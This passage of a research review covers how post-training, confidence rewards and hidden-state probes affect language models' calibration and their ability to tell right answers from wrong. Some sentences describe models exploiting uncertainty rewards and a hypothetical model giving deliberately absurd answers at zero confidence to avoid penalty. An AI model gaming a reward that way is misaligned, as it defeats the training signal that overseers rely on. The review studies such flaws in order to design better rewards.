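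Training on near misses, the wrong options from the same question, helped most. For example, "salt water" is a near miss for the question of which substance is a compound, where the right answer is table salt. Wrong options from other science questions helped less, and unrelated text about someone playing the piano helped least. Even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, so part of the effect has little to do with learning what is wrong. Subtracting a second model's score may simply correct for options whose wording is common.

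Training on correct answers made those answers more probable but hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong answers gave plausible errors more probability and correct answers less, although it never saw a correct answer during this training.

This result is weaker support for training on wrong-over-wrong pairs than it first appears, because Hamdan and Yuret's method pushes the final choice away from near misses, while DPO on ranked errors pushes the model toward them. Hamdan and Yuret's labels also mark each answer as right or wrong, not just as better or worse than another. If the two copies accurately model right and wrong answers, multiplying the ratio of their probabilities by the prior odds gives the odds that an answer is right. With four options the prior odds are 1 to 3, so a ratio of 6 means odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. This calculation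 isn't possible with labels that only mark one answer as less wrong than another. The experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the ratios would make good confidence values in practice.

The result may also be partly due to how tests are built. The method raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 83% to 96%, but a language model wrote that test's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. A model trained on the wrong endings could learn to recognize machine-written text.

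### Post-training and confident errors

Developers usually put a base model, which has only learned to predict text, through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and sometimes reinforcement learning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their finished versions on 22,267 factual questions. The finished models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768.

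The paper's tables don't fully agree. In one, Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after this training, but another shows accuracy rising on both sets of questions. The base model makes 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. The change in confident errors is in the same direction throughout, but the exact multiples are not very reliable.

The most useful comparison follows one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through the published stages of the Tülu 3 training recipe. The answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

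| After this stage | Confident right answers | Confident errors | Errors among all confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% of questions | 63 (0.3%) | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 258 (1.2%) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 621 (2.8%) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 852 (3.8%) | 13% |

A system that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.95 would become less reliable at each stage. However, the number of answers above that threshold also quadrupled. If training had raised every confidence value without changing the order, the additional answers would be ones that previously had lower confidence, and a larger share of them would be wrong. The counts are therefore compatible with rescaling. Comparing error rates at equal coverage would show whether the order got worse.

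Higher confidence also makes sampling agreement less useful for detecting errors, because if a model nearly always gives the same answer, agreement can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to the questions with confident errors, the finished models repeated the same false answer every time in 68% of cases. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 in base models and 0.51 in finished ones.

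The paper explains the growth through the margin m, the quantity inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. As m rises, the loss falls at a rate of σ(−m). This rate is positive for every finite m, so training never stops widening the gap between the two answers. The paper argues that if the pair concerns a fact the model doesn't know, the easiest way to widen the gap is to make the final probabilities more extreme. This explanation fits a pair of false birth dates better than a pair of paths through a network.

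The push weakens quickly as m grows, from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.02 at m = 3.8. In the paper's experiment, one pass of DPO over ordinary preference pairs barely changed the number of confident errors in Mistral-7B, from 1,615 to 1,630. After eight passes the number was 2,409, and accuracy had fallen from 47.6% to 43.8%. The researchers then capped m at 3.8, with a lower cap where the frozen copy was uncertain. A pair stops affecting training once its m passes the cap. With the cap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight passes and kept its accuracy. Ordinary DPO did not cause comparable growth in confident errors in Qwen3-8B.

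*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found a related effect when a model checked its own work. Before DPO, the model flagged 67.8% of its errors. After DPO on two kinds of reasoning, it flagged 44.7% and 46.3%. One reason the paper suggests is that training on answers marked as correct makes the model more confident in general, including when it should be uncertain. The share of errors flagged doesn't by itself measure discrimination, because a model that flagged every answer would score 100%.

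### Confidence that moves while the answer stays the same

Supervised fine-tuning improved confidence in *Know When You're Wrong* but quadrupled confident errors in the Tülu 3 recipe. *Know When You're Wrong* trained the model on right answers to the kinds of questions on the test and on verdicts about its own solutions, whereas the Tülu 3 data are a broad collection of example responses.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension or mathematics and tracked twelve measures of confidence, giving 216 combinations. Its "calibration" score measures how well confidence ranks answers by quality, which is closer to discrimination. The score is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Fine-tuning made the ranking worse in 112 combinations and better in 104. After correction for multiple comparisons, 43 of the declines and 47 of the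 improvements were statistically significant.

Confidence often changed for reasons unrelated to answer quality. The average probability per token tended to rise with each pass through the data, whether the answers got better or worse. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test questions. Measures based on agreement between samples tended to err in the other direction. In some experiments with two older models, nearly all the pairs of answers that became misordered did so because confidence in an answer changed while its quality stayed the same. Confidence was also slightly higher for material that resembled the training data.

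The wrong-answers-only experiment also used an average per token, and its training data resembled its test questions. If ordinary fine-tuning improves the order of confidence about as often as it worsens it, a single improvement after training on ranked errors is weak evidence that the ranking helped. A control run would fine-tune the same model on the same texts without comparing them.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked six models how likely a given answer to a question was to be correct, presenting the answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Depending on how the researchers asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the same answer appeared as the model's own. Moving the answer to the user's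 message reduced calibration error without any training.

### Ranking errors by how confidently the model made them

So far, errors have been ranked by how close they are to the right answer. They can also be ranked by the confidence stated with them, so that a less confident error ranks above a more confident one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) built this ranking into a reward for reinforcement learning in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, and Guo, Gu and colleagues later used the same reward. It gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence p. A wrong answer therefore earns −p² and a right one earns 2p − p².

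A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, and the same answer at 0.2 earns only −0.04. Among right answers the order reverses, with 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.2. If the answer has a true chance t of being right, the expected reward is

2tp − p² = t² − (p − t)²

which is highest when p equals t. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.09 on average by stating 0.3, but −0.27 by stating 0.9. If its chance is 80%, stating 0.3 earns 0.39 and stating 0.8 earns 0.64. The best number therefore depends on the question and on what the model can do with it. A pair of paths of lengths 8 and 11 has no such effect, because path 8 is the better one whether the model solves such networks always or never.

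Ranking errors by confidence teaches a model how often it is right only because the training data also contain its right answers, in the proportion in which it produces them. If the model saw only wrong answers, its reward would always be −p², where p is its stated confidence, and it would do best to state zero confidence in everything. When the data contain both, right answers raise the stated confidence and wrong answers lower it, until it settles at the share of answers that are right.

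The point for a right answer matters because, without it, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence and lose nothing. With the point, the expected reward when p = t is t², so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score fails even with the extra point. The expected reward when p = t is then t + t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t), which is negative whenever t is below about 0.65. On hard questions, the model would therefore earn more by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score avoids this problem if it is bounded and the reward for a right answer is large enough.

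### What the confidence reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so some questions were visibly harder to answer than others. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward only for right answers. They then tested both models on a standard version of the task, HotpotQA, with all the necessary paragraphs present, and on six other datasets.

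| | Right-answer reward, stated confidence | Right-answer reward, token probability | Right-answer reward, separate classifier | Confidence reward, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: ECE | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Six other datasets: ECE | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the right-answer reward (63.0%) and the confidence reward (62.1%), so a change in accuracy cannot explain the better calibration. Rescaling cannot explain it either, because the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

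A readout change could explain the HotpotQA result. With the right-answer reward, the model's stated confidence was useless, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, so the output already contained information that the stated number left out. This agrees with Guo, Gu and colleagues, who found that the same reward hardly changed the geometry of the hidden states. On the other six datasets, the model's stated confidence after the confidence reward did better than every measure taken from the comparison model, so more than the readout may have changed there. But the model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, which gave it more chance to find its mistakes.

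When the researchers left out that analysis, ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. Adding the analysis to the model trained on right answers alone reduced its ECE only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore reduced ECE much more than the analysis did.

They also fitted a linear probe to the final layer of the comparison model, but the probe reached an AUROC of only 0.55. Token probabilities from the same model reached 0.72, so the probe missed information that the model had. A weak result from one probe therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a signal of its own errors.

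In mathematics, the confidence reward had a similar benefit, but the separate classifier did better. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47 with the right-answer reward and 0.67 with the confidence reward, while the classifier reached 0.78. The model matched the classifier only after the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of uncertainty analysis, which reduced its accuracy on unrelated tasks to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the right-answer reward. The model was also still overconfident on unfamiliar material after training with the confidence reward. Its ECE was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

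Other papers try to teach the same order in different ways. *ConfTuner* uses a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. *UCPO* reports that existing rewards for uncertainty can lead models to exploit the reward or remain overconfident. It adjusts the weight of uncertain answers during training.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that the Brier reward works poorly for long texts. Two responses to the same question contain different claims, so their rewards differ mostly because of what they claim rather than how well their confidence fits. The paper therefore uses DPO. It takes a response that states a confidence for each claim, lowers the confidence of wrong claims, raises that of right ones, and trains the model to prefer the corrected version. For a wrong claim, this creates a wrong-over-wrong pair in which both sides make the same mistake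 and differ only in their stated confidence. The model can't satisfy this preference by changing its style or finding a better answer. Unlike a closeness pair, it directly trains the confidence that a system would use to decide whether to abstain.

### Rewarding a model for judging itself well

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second level of self-assessment. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence it writes, and a sentence counts as faithful if the score is close to the sentence's sampling agreement. The model also predicts what share of its sentences will be faithful.

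The quality of that prediction changes how strongly the model learns from a response. If F is the actual share of faithful sentences and F′ the predicted share, the quality is

Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

When a response is more faithful than the average of its group, the training multiplies the part of its learning signal that concerns faithfulness by 1 + Z. If four of five sentences are faithful, a model that predicted 0.8 has Z = 1, which doubles that part of the signal, while a model that predicted 0.2 has Z = 0.64, which multiplies it by 1.64. Among these more faithful responses, those with better self-judgment count for more. Some of the benefit might come from the extra weight itself, because even a poor self-judgment never reduces the factor below 1.

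The researchers trained on 2,000 factual questions and tested on ten tasks. They scored faithfulness from 0 to 1. They also report a Brier score that compares sampling agreement with whether the answers were right.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: Brier score | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness | Qwen3-8B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
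| With self-judgment | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.19 |

For Qwen3-8B, self-judgment raised faithfulness most outside the training task. On new questions of the kind used in training, it raised faithfulness from 0.75 to 0.85. On one of the other tasks, it raised faithfulness from 0.20 to 0.82. Accuracy changed little, from 59% to 57% for Qwen3-8B and from 40% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, faithfulness measures whether stated confidence matches how consistently the model answers, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same false answer in all ten samples, a faithful statement of confidence is close to 100%. A model could be faithful while confidently making the kind of repeated errors that Huang and colleagues often found. Liu and colleagues also rewarded accuracy and agreement between confidence and correctness, but greater faithfulness can still come with less accurate confidence.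 Llama-3.1-8B became more faithful when they added self-judgment to the reward, but its Brier score worsened from 0.20 to 0.26.

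## What probes find in hidden states

Even without training on ranked errors, a language model's hidden states contain a lot of information about which factual questions it will get right. They contain much less about which of two answers to the same question is better, which is what wrong-over-wrong pairs train a model to judge. Both findings come from linear probes, which can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with a model knowing its own limits.

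### Fitting and testing a probe

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to two open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The larger model was Qwen3-14B.

1. The model answered about 10,000 questions from the training part of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, once each. Another language model marked the answers, and about 73% were right.
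2. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before each final answer, a list of 5,120 numbers. They had tried seven positions, and only this one worked reliably across models and datasets.
3. They chose the weights w and offset b that minimize

   −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + (1/C) ‖w‖², with p = σ(w · h + b)

   where h is the hidden state and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is small when p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The second part penalizes large weights, which would let the probe exploit accidents in the training examples.
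4. They repeated this for all 40 layers and eleven values of C, and picked the best combination on a separate set of TriviaQA questions. It used layer 24.
5. They tested the finished probe on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions and on 1,000 questions from each of three other datasets, with ten sampled answers per question.

Testing a probe on datasets other than TriviaQA checks whether it has learned only that dataset's quirks. Other controls rule out other explanations. Ghosh and colleagues used several of them in an audit whose hypotheses and pass rules they fixed in advance.

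They shuffled the labels, for instance, and refitted the probes. Each combination of model and task had only 300 training questions, and the hidden states had up to 3,584 numbers, so a probe could memorize even random labels. On new questions, probes fitted to shuffled labels should have an AUROC near 0.5, and repeating the shuffle 20 times shows how far chance alone can raise it. They also fitted probes to the model's input before the first layer. At the last token of the prompt, that input contains nothing specific to the question, so the AUROC should again be near 0.5. It was 0.634 for one combination, which they discarded.

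A third control is a classifier that uses only the words of the question. Suppose a model gets most questions about medieval bishops wrong. A probe could predict those errors by detecting the topic, but a classifier could also predict them from the word "bishop". If the two predict errors equally well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has computed anything about its own chance of being right. If the probe uses the hidden state after the answer, the baseline also needs to include the answer's words, as in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*.

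### Telling questions apart and telling answers apart

For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues compared the probe with the confidence the model stated in the same responses. EntityQuestions has questions about named people, places and things, NQ-open has questions people typed into Google, and SimpleQA has short factual questions that are hard for models.

| | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | NQ-open | SimpleQA |
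|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 26.7% | 44.0% | 6.6% |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.529 | 0.436 | 0.661 |
| ECE, probe | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| AUROC of probe, all answers | 0.948 | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| AUROC of probe, answers to the same question | 0.743 | 0.700 | 0.587 | 0.561 |

Across both models and all four datasets, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of stated confidence. The gap was this large partly because stated confidence was much too high. A rescaling fitted to TriviaQA reduced its ECE on new TriviaQA questions to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. But the probe also had information that stated confidence lacked. Its AUROC was 0.948, while that of stated confidence remained 0.825 after rescaling. On the other three datasets, the rescaled confidence had an average ECE of 0.274, against 0.056 for the probe.

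Most of that information was about the question. Across all questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one 65.0% of the time for Qwen and 63.7% for Ministral-3-8B, the smaller model. Ranking answers by how often the model gave them did about as well, at 63.7% and 66.9%. The probe therefore helped little in choosing an answer. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, the answer with the highest probe score was right on 77.8% of questions and the most common answer on 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was right on 87.9% of questions, so a better way of choosing could have raised accuracy by up to about 10 points.

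Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, show even more directly that much of the signal exists before the model answers. They read the hidden state after the question but before the model generated any tokens. A probe on this state gives every sampled answer to a question the same score, so its AUROC within a question is exactly 0.5. Yet in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe fitted to trivia questions predicted success on various other knowledge datasets better than the models' stated confidence did.

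To decide when to abstain, a model mainly needs information about questions, which its hidden states often already contain. Training on ranked errors instead teaches the weaker comparison between answers. If this training does make a model better at abstaining, a likely reason is that it happens to connect the model's output to the information about questions, even though no training pair compares one question with another.

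Xi and colleagues fitted their probe to about one answer per question, so its training didn't require it to distinguish between two answers to the same question. A probe fitted to such pairs might improve on the weak result within questions. Their labels also mark answers only as right or wrong, so the 65% doesn't measure how well hidden states separate a slightly wrong answer from a very wrong one.

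*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that pass the hidden state through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions beyond a baseline that included question difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. The findings differ partly because the studies define a model's own signal differently. Xi and colleagues fully count the probe's ability to recognize hard questions, while the looped-model experiment measures only what hidden states add after accounting for difficulty.

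A probe that ranks questions well may still put the threshold in the wrong place. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe, without refitting it, to mathematics problems, of which Qwen solved 94% in the responses they scored. The probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.398.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

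A probe needs access to hidden states, so Xi and colleagues tried to transfer its scores to the confidence that a model states. They sampled 20 responses to each training question and scored each one with the probe. They then replaced every numerical confidence in the response, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score. In one example, the model named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe gave York 66.5%, so the new label was 66, which is better but still much too high.

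Another language model rejected responses whose wording conflicted with the new number. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses. For comparison, they trained other copies with different confidence labels. The table gives averages over the three datasets that supplied no training questions.

| Confidence label in training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
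|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reasoning model) | 25.8% | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The number the model had stated | 28.1% | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Share of sampled answers that were right | 27.8% | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe score of the response | 27.9% | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 28.0% | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Accuracy can't explain the differences between the trained copies, because it is nearly the same in all of them. Pure rescaling can't explain the rise in AUROC either. The natural explanation is that training changed how the models use information already in their hidden states, since the labels came from hidden states of the same family of models. But it would take new probes on the trained copies to tell whether their hidden states improved too.

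The method in the last row is almost the reverse of training on ranked errors. It gives every response to a question the same label, so the label doesn't show which answer is better. It produced the lowest ECE, so good calibration on these tasks evidently doesn't require a model to learn any order among its answers to a question.

Surprisingly, the share of right answers was a worse label than the probe's score, even though it was a better estimate of the model's true accuracy on a question. With ten samples, its typical error was 0.077, compared with 0.187 for the average probe score. Xi and colleagues trained two hybrids to separate the effect of the labels' order from that of their values. ECE on the three new datasets stayed at 0.233 when the hybrid combined the order from the share of right answers with the probe's values, but fell to 0.145 when it combined the probe's order with the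 values from the share of right answers. Most of the benefit came from questions that the models almost never answered correctly.

Their explanation is that a model can learn to report what its hidden states already encode but can only memorize the rest, one training question at a time. They say their evidence is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Ranking errors by an external measure such as path length may depend on distinctions that the model's hidden states barely encode. If the explanation is right, the model might memorize those distinctions without learning to apply them to new questions.

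Training may not use a signal even when the model has one internally. Xi and colleagues also tried a version of Damani and colleagues' confidence reward on Qwen3-14B. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure is weak evidence against the reward in general. Answer correctness can also provide good training labels, without a probe. *ConfTuner*'s method, which trains the stated confidence directly on whether answers are right, reached an AUROC of 0.815 on the same three datasets, higher than the probe-trained models, with an ECE of 0.125.

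### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied the geometry of three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find out why stated confidence doesn't reflect more of the usable signal that hidden states appear to contain. They fitted one probe to predict how often a model solves a problem in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states when asked only for a rating. Both probes worked in Qwen2.5-7B, explaining 55% and 85% of the variation on new questions, respectively.

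Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model is overconfident because it fails to read out a signal it has, not because it lacks knowledge.

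The angle alone doesn't support that conclusion. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.04 means only that the probes' weights have nothing obvious in common. Probes with perpendicular weights can still agree. Suppose the accuracy probe uses only the first number in the hidden state and the confidence probe uses only the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if the two numbers always rise and fall together, the probes will rank every question the same way.

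The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on how one finds them. When Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine reached +0.26. When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this reversal "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they read the hidden state before the model has written anything, so the instruction to solve the problem must be enough to produce it.

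Their steering experiments provide stronger evidence because they change the hidden state instead of only reading it. Miao and Ungar asked each question with eleven versions of the prompt, which encouraged different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state in low-confidence replies from the average in high-confidence replies, then averaged over questions to get a vector v. While the model generated its rating, they replaced each hidden state h at one layer with

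h + α v

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 48% without steering, 18% at α = −0.75 and 88% at α = 0.75. A vector computed from mathematics problems also moved confidence on trivia and general knowledge, although the effect in Qwen was small.

Vectors from base models also changed stated confidence in the instruction-tuned versions. In the tuned Llama, α = −0.75 lowered it from 88% to 11%. The direction that controls stated confidence therefore at least partly survived further training. Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models may also keep their knowledge of when they are wrong but fail to express it. However, the transferred vector controls stated confidence, so its success doesn't show that the separate accuracy signal survived. Since the vector comes from prompts that encouraged high or low confidence,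 it may also partly encode compliance with that instruction.

Finally, they combined the two directions. The accuracy probe estimated the model's chance of solving each mathematics problem, and the researchers picked the α that would make the model state roughly that probability. ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. This shows that the hidden states contain enough information for a well-calibrated statement, but not that the model can use this information itself, because the estimate came from the researchers' probe and they steered the model to state it.

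### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe may also succeed because some questions are hard for every model. The audit by Ghosh and colleagues addresses part of this concern. They found that the words of a factual question usually predicted disagreement between samples as well as an early layer did. For the tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on questions about obscure subjects, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70 at the earliest layer where it worked, while predictions from the question's words had an AUROC of 0.79.

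Deeper layers did better, and in all eleven factual settings the best layer beat the word classifier, by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. The smaller margins mean little, because the researchers picked the best of 21 layers on about 100 questions, where an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. This finer comparison of layers was also not in the plan they had fixed in advance. On school mathematics, the word classifier was hardly better than guessing in two of the four usable settings, while the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.7. Word counts can explain much of the early signal for factual questions, but probably not everything that probes find.

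Their comparison of confidence measures also included the probe, which had an ECE of 0.050 and a resolution of 0.052. Both values fell between those of stated confidence, which had the lower ECE, and sampling agreement, which had twice the resolution of stated confidence.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding control, predicting whether one model would answer a question correctly from the hidden states of another model that had read the same question. If a model has private information about its own chances of being right, a probe on its own states should do better. On the full test sets, it mostly didn't. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicted one model's success usually predicted the other's too.

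Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states had a small advantage on the factual questions in this set. On TriviaQA, the advantage was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. It was absent in early layers and grew with depth, which would fit a model retrieving facts it happens to have learned. There was no advantage in mathematics at any depth.

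Other comparisons have found equally little private information. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a large model fine-tuned to predict whether another model's answers were correct did so better than that model did for its own answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested models that interpret images. A probe found a clear signal about which image conditions cause a model trouble in only one of the models, and probes on two other models' hidden states predicted that model's trouble nearly as well.

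Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked the same question about models' stated confidence. They asked 20 models from several companies to answer yes or no to whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. When one model said yes and another said no, they checked whether the confident model did better. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 0 if confidence does not predict which model will do better. On general-knowledge questions it was 0.037, and it vanished for pairs of models with similar overall accuracy. The models largely agreed on which questions looked hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

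Mathematics was an apparent exception, with a correlation of 0.072. The signal came from pairs of a reasoning model and an ordinary one, because reasoning models often solved the problem while considering whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. Trying the problem first is still a good method for someone who wants reliable abstention.

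In most of the tests, the average estimate from all the models predicted a model's success better than the model's own estimate did. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 for the group average and 0.630 for GPT-4o's own answers over 20 samples. These experiments measure what models output, so they can't rule out private information in the hidden states. Ashuach and colleagues' results suggest that hidden states contain some private information for factual questions, but not much.

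A shared signal of difficulty is useful for abstention, since a model usually fails on questions that other models fail on, but it makes it harder to tell what training has changed. Suppose a probe predicts a model's errors better after the model is trained on ranked errors. The hidden states may have improved, or the remaining errors may be more concentrated on questions that are hard for all models. One could check by predicting the trained model's errors from the hidden states of a model that had no such training. If those predictions improve just as much, the trained model's hidden states are not the reason.

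### What a probe reads and what a model uses

A probe can also detect whether the model judges an answer to be right, rather than whether it is right. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated judgement from correctness in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu kept one right and one wrong answer from the same model, then prompted the model to judge each one. These judgements are usually correct, but a model sometimes accepts a wrong answer, such as 197 for 14 × 14, or rejects a right one.

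Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right answers, without using the model's opinions. Lu used the direction found on mathematics problems to score answers to questions about films, and vice versa. When opinion and fact conflicted, the direction tended to follow opinion, ranking wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected 57% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and task. Lu then split the direction into a part associated with opinion and a part associated with correctness. Only the opinion part carried over to the other task, and neither shuffled labels nor random directions reproduced this difference.

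In each of these conflicts, following opinion means being wrong about the facts, so a direction that mixes the two and leans toward opinion does worse than guessing. On ordinary answers, where opinion and fact mostly agree, the same direction could predict correctness well. It misses the errors that the model believes, which are also the most harmful if the model doesn't abstain. Xi and colleagues found the same weakness when they asked multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong option every time, it was right on only 4% of its answers. The probe still gave those answers an average of 67%, and the model's stated confidence was 89%.

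A probe can predict correctness perfectly from a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. For example, one number in the hidden state could be 1 whenever the answer will be right and 0 otherwise, while every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe on that number would have an AUROC of 1, but removing the number wouldn't change the model's output. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes. Miao and Ungar did this for the direction of stated confidence, but for the accuracy direction they showed only that a researcher can read it.

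## Hidden states compared before and after training

Yao and colleagues did not probe their models' hidden states, so evidence on how training changes them has to come from studies of general instruction tuning, rewards for accurate confidence, and training a model to predict its own accuracy. These studies apply to training on ranked errors only by analogy. On the whole, they suggest that training mostly changes how a model uses information it already had, but hardly any of them measured how well hidden states predicted correctness both before and after training.

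### A direction for truth that survives tuning

Developers often publish both a base model and its post-trained version, so researchers can compare the two without training anything. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They showed each model short statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France", preceded by two true and two false examples, and recorded the hidden state h at the last token. They subtracted the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones, and used the resulting direction t as the weights of a probe, σ(h · t). They built each probe from five datasets and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B.

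| Statements about | Base model, own probe | Tuned model, own probe | Tuned model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish-English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

On the tuned model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% and the tuned model's own probe 92.7%. The two directions also worked almost equally well for steering. When the researchers added the base model's direction to the tuned model's hidden states to reverse its verdicts on cities, they got 90% of a complete reversal, compared with 88% for the tuned model's own direction.

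Some directions do not carry over from the base model to the tuned one. Du and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusal, using harmful and harmless requests in place of true and false statements. Adding its own refusal direction made the tuned model refuse all the harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Tuning also added new representations of facts. Hidden states copied from the base model into the tuned one still produced the right verdict, but those copied from the tuned model into the base one often did not.

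The table also allows a before-and-after comparison that Du and colleagues don't make. With each model's own probe, average accuracy rose from 89.5% to 92.7%, so truth may have become slightly easier to read from the hidden states. But most of the gain came from the statements about cities, and accuracy fell on two datasets. The base model's direction didn't cause its lower accuracy on the cities, since the same direction did very well there in the tuned model. Tuning may have moved true and false statements further apart along that direction, or it may only have shifted the hidden states relative to a fixed cutoff, since the formula has no offset b to correct for such a shift. AUROC would distinguish these explanations because it doesn't depend on a cutoff.

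These probes classify statements that researchers supplied, which differs from predicting whether the model's own answer is right. If a model holds a false belief, its hidden states will probably represent the false answer much like a true one, as in the conflicts that Lu studied. Still, a direction that survives full post-training probably also survives the much lighter intervention of DPO on a few thousand ranked errors.

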